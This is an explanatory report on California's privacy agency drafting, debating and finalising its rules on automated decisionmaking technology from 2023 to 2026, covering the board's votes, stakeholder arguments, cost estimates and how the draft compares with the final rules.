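De la Torre described the text as a staff draft. She said it should have been labeled that way from the start, but that the mistake was noticed too late to correct on the agency's website. She said the subcommittee had not "had a full opportunity to review it", and that she expected to bring the subcommittee's own version to the next meeting. Laird disagreed, saying staff had held "multiple rounds of discussions with the subcommittee".

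The documents give each side some support. The materials list on the California Privacy Protection Agency's *December 8, 2023 Board Meeting* (2023) page names the subcommittee on the risk assessment draft but not on the ADMT draft. But the agency's ADMT text labels behavioral advertising a "subcommittee option", so the subcommittee clearly contributed something. Most likely, staff wrote the text with the subcommittee's comments, and the subcommittee never formally approved it.

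The question affected who would write the next version. De la Torre wanted to rebuild the draft around named rights. Le first suggested that the subcommittee keep it for two more weeks, then decided that staff were better placed to combine the large amount of feedback from the other members. Urban proposed that each member give comments to staff separately. De la Torre objected that members who disagreed should talk to each other at a public meeting, and she did not want the next draft to arrive with a request to start formal rulemaking. Mactaggart shared that concern because the economic analysis would be finished by then and any objection could derail the process. Urban changed the wording to "possible advancement", which left the board free to discuss the text again before advancing it.

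The board then took three votes, all 5-0:

| Draft | What the board told staff to do |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | Prepare it for formal rulemaking |
| Risk assessments | Collect members' comments and bring back a revised draft |
| ADMT | Collect members' comments and bring back a revised draft |

Mactaggart voted for the audit rules but put on record that he still objected to a sentence about assessing harms to consumers. WilmerHale's *CPPA Discusses Cybersecurity Audit, Risk Assessment and ADMT Regulatory Proposals* (2023) suggested that the revisions might narrow the definition of ADMT.

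The motion gave the work on the ADMT draft to staff, although Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Debates Scope of Automated Decisions* and Mondaq both reported that the draft had gone back to a subcommittee. De la Torre proposed the motion, even though she had wanted the subcommittee to do the work, and Le seconded it.

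## What business groups and advocates wanted, and what the final rules kept

On 8 December, members of the public had three minutes each to speak just before the votes. Business groups mostly wanted the agency to cut the draft or leave the subject to elected officials. Consumer and privacy groups wanted the agency to keep the draft and strengthen parts of it. No labor union spoke, but unions and labor researchers became some of the draft's main defenders once staff began to narrow it.

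### The first responses

Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which has more than 14,000 members, said the rules went beyond the CCPA and at times would "veer into rewriting the law". Daylami cited the new opt-outs for behavioral advertising and for training as examples, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript. CalChamber also opposed letting employees opt out of job-related tools that the business needed.

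Peter Leroe-Munoz of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represents more than 300 companies, argued that a training opt-out would make models worse and more biased. He also said it would not improve privacy, because developers use the data "generically". His argument about bias is plausible if the people who opt out differ from those who don't. His privacy argument is weaker, because the faceprints used to train facial recognition come from particular people, and since January 2025 the CCPA has recognized that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it.

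Alex Torres of the Bay Area Council, which represents 320 large employers, said the definitions could cover "even simple algorithms". He also objected to requiring companies to present risk assessments to their boards of directors. Two small-business speakers, Edwin Lombard and Tyler Gerlach, wanted the agency to follow the governor and legislature, and Gerlach pointed to Governor Gavin Newsom's recent executive order on AI. Many of the firms they spoke for would have fallen below the CCPA's thresholds, but by November 2024 Lombard was warning that small firms would suffer if large ones left California, according to *CPPA to initiate formal ADMT rulemaking process*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

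The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, responded first with *California Privacy Agency Releases Draft Rules for Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2023), which came out the day after the draft and mostly summarized it. At the meeting, EPIC's Suzanne Bernstein backed the opt-outs and called for a default ban on profiling minors for behavioral advertising. The draft's opt-in rule already came close to such a ban for children whose age a business knew. She also wanted a universal opt-out from behavioral advertising, so that people would not have to ask each company separately.

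Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports praised the broad definition because a tool can be risky even when a human can step in. She wanted the agency to bar any tool whose denials a business could not explain specifically and accurately. She also asked that the pre-use notice describe what happens to people who opt out. The final rules included only the second, much smaller request.

### Whether the agency had the authority

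CalChamber kept up its legal objection throughout the rulemaking. On its advocacy site's page *California Privacy Protection Agency*, CalChamber calls the ADMT clause that voters approved "a narrow provision" and says nothing in the statute gives the agency authority over artificial intelligence. In its formal comments, CalChamber (2025) added that the agency was encroaching on work by the legislature and governor.

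The argument is stronger against some other parts of the draft, but it is weak against the inclusion of tools that merely assist a human, because the clause has no words limiting it to fully automated decisions. When Shaikh defended the staff's broad reading again in March 2024, Mactaggart replied that the California wording came from European law, where the right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. But if the drafters borrowed the European text and left out its main limit, the natural reading is that the limit does not apply. Mactaggart presumably knows what he intended when he campaigned for the measure, but his intent matters less than the text voters approved.

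The agency's authority over behavioral advertising is harder to judge. The statutory definition of profiling includes predicting someone's interests and behavior, which is how this kind of advertising works. But Daylami argued that voters had contemplated only cross-context advertising, so the agency could not extend the rules to a company's advertising to its own customers.

CalChamber's case is strongest on training, because the clause gives people rights over the use of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), and building a tool arguably differs from using it.

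The clause doesn't mention artificial intelligence, but a tool that makes decisions about people is still automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) if it uses AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency eventually deleted the term "artificial intelligence" from the rules. But it said in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, which explains each late change, that the rules may apply to AI "whether stated expressly or not", so the deletion probably changed less than the business groups hoped.

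Both de la Torre and Worthe expected lawsuits over the rules. In March 2024, Le said he thought the draft was within the statute and wanted that view on record in case a court read the transcript. According to the law firm Metaverse Law, the agency said at its November 2024 meeting that someone had already sued it for failing to issue rules on the ADMT opt-out.

### The narrower draft of early 2024

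Staff released a revised text in February 2024. A tool that helped a human decide would now count as ADMT only if it "substantially" facilitated the decision, meaning its output was a key factor. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) also excluded spreadsheets, calculators, spellcheckers and similar software, unless a business used them as ADMT. De la Torre asked whether the spreadsheet that weights her students' grades would count. Le thought it would not, but pointed out that someone could build an entire decision system in Excel.

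The revised draft also let a business refuse some opt-outs if it offered an appeal to a human. This partly met De la Torre's December request for a right to human intervention. Staff dropped the requirement that businesses state in the pre-use notice whether anyone had evaluated the tool for validity, reliability and fairness.

Neither side liked the result. Mactaggart told the board on 8 March that the definition still amounted to "all software". He preferred Colorado's approach, in which people cannot opt out if a human reviews the decision and uses the software only as an input. Gedye saw the word "substantially" as a loophole because companies often say their tools only assist. She cited research by Cornell, Data & Society and Consumer Reports that found similar wording had hampered compliance with New York City's law on bias in AI hiring tools.

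Labor representatives were now taking part. Bruno O'Neal of the California Nurses Association said that hospitals describe their algorithms as advisory, but that many nurses risk discipline if they don't follow them. Time pressure and fear of liability also push nurses to comply, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript. O'Neal added that nurses use notices about the technology to organize and bargain over its effects, so a notice can be useful even to workers who never opt out. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center feared that employers would in effect exempt themselves from the rules by deciding that their own tools were not a key factor in decisions.

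IAPP's *After contentious meeting, CPPA moves AI rules forward* reported that the board voted 3–2 to let staff prepare the paperwork for formal rulemaking, with Mactaggart and de la Torre against. De la Torre wanted two more months to find a text that all five members could support, because she expected to have to defend it in court. Worthe thought the vote on adoption was the one that mattered. Le said the agency would do better to start with broad rules and narrow them, because businesses comment on rules far more than the groups that want to expand them.

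### Formal rulemaking and its price

Staff held three public sessions in May 2024, and in July the board postponed a decision on the combined package, according to LexBlog. De la Torre had left by the time the board voted 4–1 on 8 November to begin formal rulemaking, with Mactaggart opposed. He warned that the rules would let people opt out even of contextual advertisements, which are based on the page rather than the person viewing it. "At some meaningful level this will break the Internet," he said, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Advances Regulations, Might Loosen Rules on Automated Decisions*. Le voted yes but had moved closer to Mactaggart's position, saying he did not want risk assessments "for a Booking.com reservation".

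Cost had become a serious objection. The agency's impact assessment, quoted in the National Law Review, estimated the direct cost to businesses at $3.5 billion in the first year. *Fasten Your Seatbelts*, a briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie, reported a projected loss of 98,000 jobs and a $31 billion fall in investment. It also listed direct costs of $1.08 billion "over the first 10 years", which must be a yearly average, because the first year alone would cost three times as much.

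These numbers cover the whole package, including cybersecurity audits, so the ADMT rules account for only part of them. They exclude firms based outside California. They are also based on the November 2024 text, which was much broader than the one the board adopted.

The National Law Review listed Governor Newsom among the commenters who asked the agency to be mindful of rules that might stifle AI innovation. In March 2024, Worthe had pressed staff to seek the views of the governor's office, and Laird had agreed to ask but could not guarantee an answer. Lombard told the March meeting that legislators had recently introduced more than 20 AI measures, and he feared that small firms would face conflicting demands.

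The California Privacy Protection Agency opened the comment period on 22 November 2024 and extended it to 19 February 2025 because of the Los Angeles wildfires. On 9 May it published a much narrower text. Seventy commenters responded with more than 575 pages, according to National Law Review's *California Privacy Regulator Moves to Finalize Long-Awaited CCPA Regulations*. Labor and consumer groups called the changes a significant retreat, while some critics thought the May text was still too broad. The agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which answers the comments, records a complaint that the text could cover hiring platforms, inventory systems and software for routine bonuses.

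The agency made no further substantive changes. The board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025, this time unanimously, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September. Mactaggart, who had voted against the two earlier steps, now wanted to "move forward and remove a lot of uncertainty", as IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reported.

### What changed between the draft and the final rules

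The last column of the table names people and groups who had asked for that kind of change. Several had asked for more than they got.

| Subject | November 2023 draft | Final rules | Whose request the change met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of ADMT | Makes a decision, carries it out or helps a human make it | Replaces human decisionmaking, or substantially replaces it, with no human involvement | Business groups, Mactaggart |
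| Significant decisions | Finance, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, work, healthcare, essential goods and services | Insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services removed, along with decisions about "access" | Mactaggart on "access"; business groups on scope generally |
| Workers and students | Opt-out from profiling, even with no decision | Opt-out only for significant decisions; risk assessment for some systematic observation | CalChamber, Mactaggart |
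| Public places | Opt-out from profiling anywhere open to the public | No opt-out; risk assessment for some profiling based on presence in a sensitive location | Mactaggart; commenters who raised sensitive locations |
| Behavioral advertising | Opt-out, including for a firm's own customers (option) | Removed | CalChamber |
| Training | Opt-out (option) | No opt-out; risk assessment for some uses | Silicon Valley Leadership Group, CalChamber |
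| Opt-out exceptions | Security, fraud, safety, and services the consumer requested | Human appeal; some decisions on hiring, admission, work allocation and pay | De la Torre on human review; CalChamber on employment |
| Access | Notice of a denial, then an explanation on request | Explanation on request, without trade secrets; no denial notice | Mactaggart, in part |
| Risk assessments | Ban on processing if risks outweigh benefits; abridged versions to the agency (option) | Ban replaced by a statement of the statute's goal; summary information to the agency | Business groups, Mactaggart |

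The new definition matters most, because a tool outside it creates none of the ADMT duties. Human review takes a tool out of the definition only if the reviewer knows how to interpret its output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who reads a credit score and then decides for herself would meet that test. The 2023 draft would have covered that score, but under the final rules the bank would owe the applicant no notice, opt-out or explanation.

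In principle, the test also addresses part of the nurses' complaint, because a reviewer who faces discipline for overruling the software arguably has no real authority to change its decision. But the business is the first to judge whether the reviewer has that authority, and a person who never gets a notice has little reason to question its judgment. Bernhardt raised this concern about the earlier wording, and it applies at least as well to the final wording.

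In one respect, California may now require less than Colorado, which Mactaggart held up as the moderate model. Shaikh read Colorado's rules as requiring a risk assessment for significant profiling regardless of the level of human involvement. California's requirement for significant decisions applies only to tools that meet the narrower definition of ADMT. A business using a tool with proper human review is therefore exempt unless it needs an assessment for another reason, such as processing sensitive information.

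The agency also decided the dispute over gig work mostly against the drivers. The rules now treat the allocation of work as a significant decision only for employees, so they seem not to cover a rideshare company assigning trips to independent contractors. They still appear to cover decisions about contractors' pay.

The final rules give Ana, the rejected applicant, some protection. The software still counts as ADMT because nobody at the warehouse company reads resumes that score below 70, and hiring is still a significant decision. The company must therefore give her a notice before using the software. The notice must explain how the company would decide if she opted out, as Gedye had asked. Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* confirms that this applies to job applicants.

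Ana's ability to opt out is less certain, because the company might qualify for the hiring exception. It could also refuse her request if it let her appeal to a human reviewer. According to the National Law Review, the reviewer would have to consider what she submitted and have the authority to reverse the result. Once the company had rejected her, an appeal might be more useful to her than the original opt-out.

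A rejected applicant would have to remember to ask for an explanation, though, because the company no longer has to tell her about that right when it turns her down. Gedye had complained in March 2024 that the two-step process could leave a rejected tenant waiting two months for the reasons, and she wanted them included in the first notice. The agency instead removed that notice. This answers Mactaggart's question about writing to 9,999 applicants, but it disadvantages those who have forgotten what they read on the application page.

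The final risk assessment rules are much weaker than the draft but still apply widely. They cover some training, including training for facial or emotion recognition, and some profiling of people in certain places. Metaverse Law listed clinics, food pantries, union offices and places of worship among those places. Businesses no longer have to state how much money they make from the processing, a requirement Mactaggart had attacked and then accepted in 2023. They now have 30 days, up from five business days, to hand over a full report when the agency or attorney general asks for it.

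The ADMT rules did not include EPIC's universal opt-out. The agency came closest through separate legislation, backing a 2024 bill that would have required browsers and devices to let people send an opt-out signal and sponsoring another bill on such signals in 2025.

### The position in December 2026

In 2025, before the rules were finished, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that could have taken away much of their effect. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws and regulations on AI or automated decisions. Maureen Mahoney, the California Privacy Protection Agency's deputy director, told its board that the agency had lobbied against the moratorium and that the Senate had removed it (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025, July transcript).

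The package took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses got more time to meet the hardest requirements. Those already processing data in ways that require a risk assessment have until 31 December 2027 to complete one. The first submissions to the agency are due by 1 April 2028, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

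California's ADMT duties begin on 1 January 2027, and any business already using ADMT for significant decisions there must have its notices ready by then. Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaces that state's earlier AI law, starts on the same day, so a company that hires in both states must meet two new sets of rules at once.
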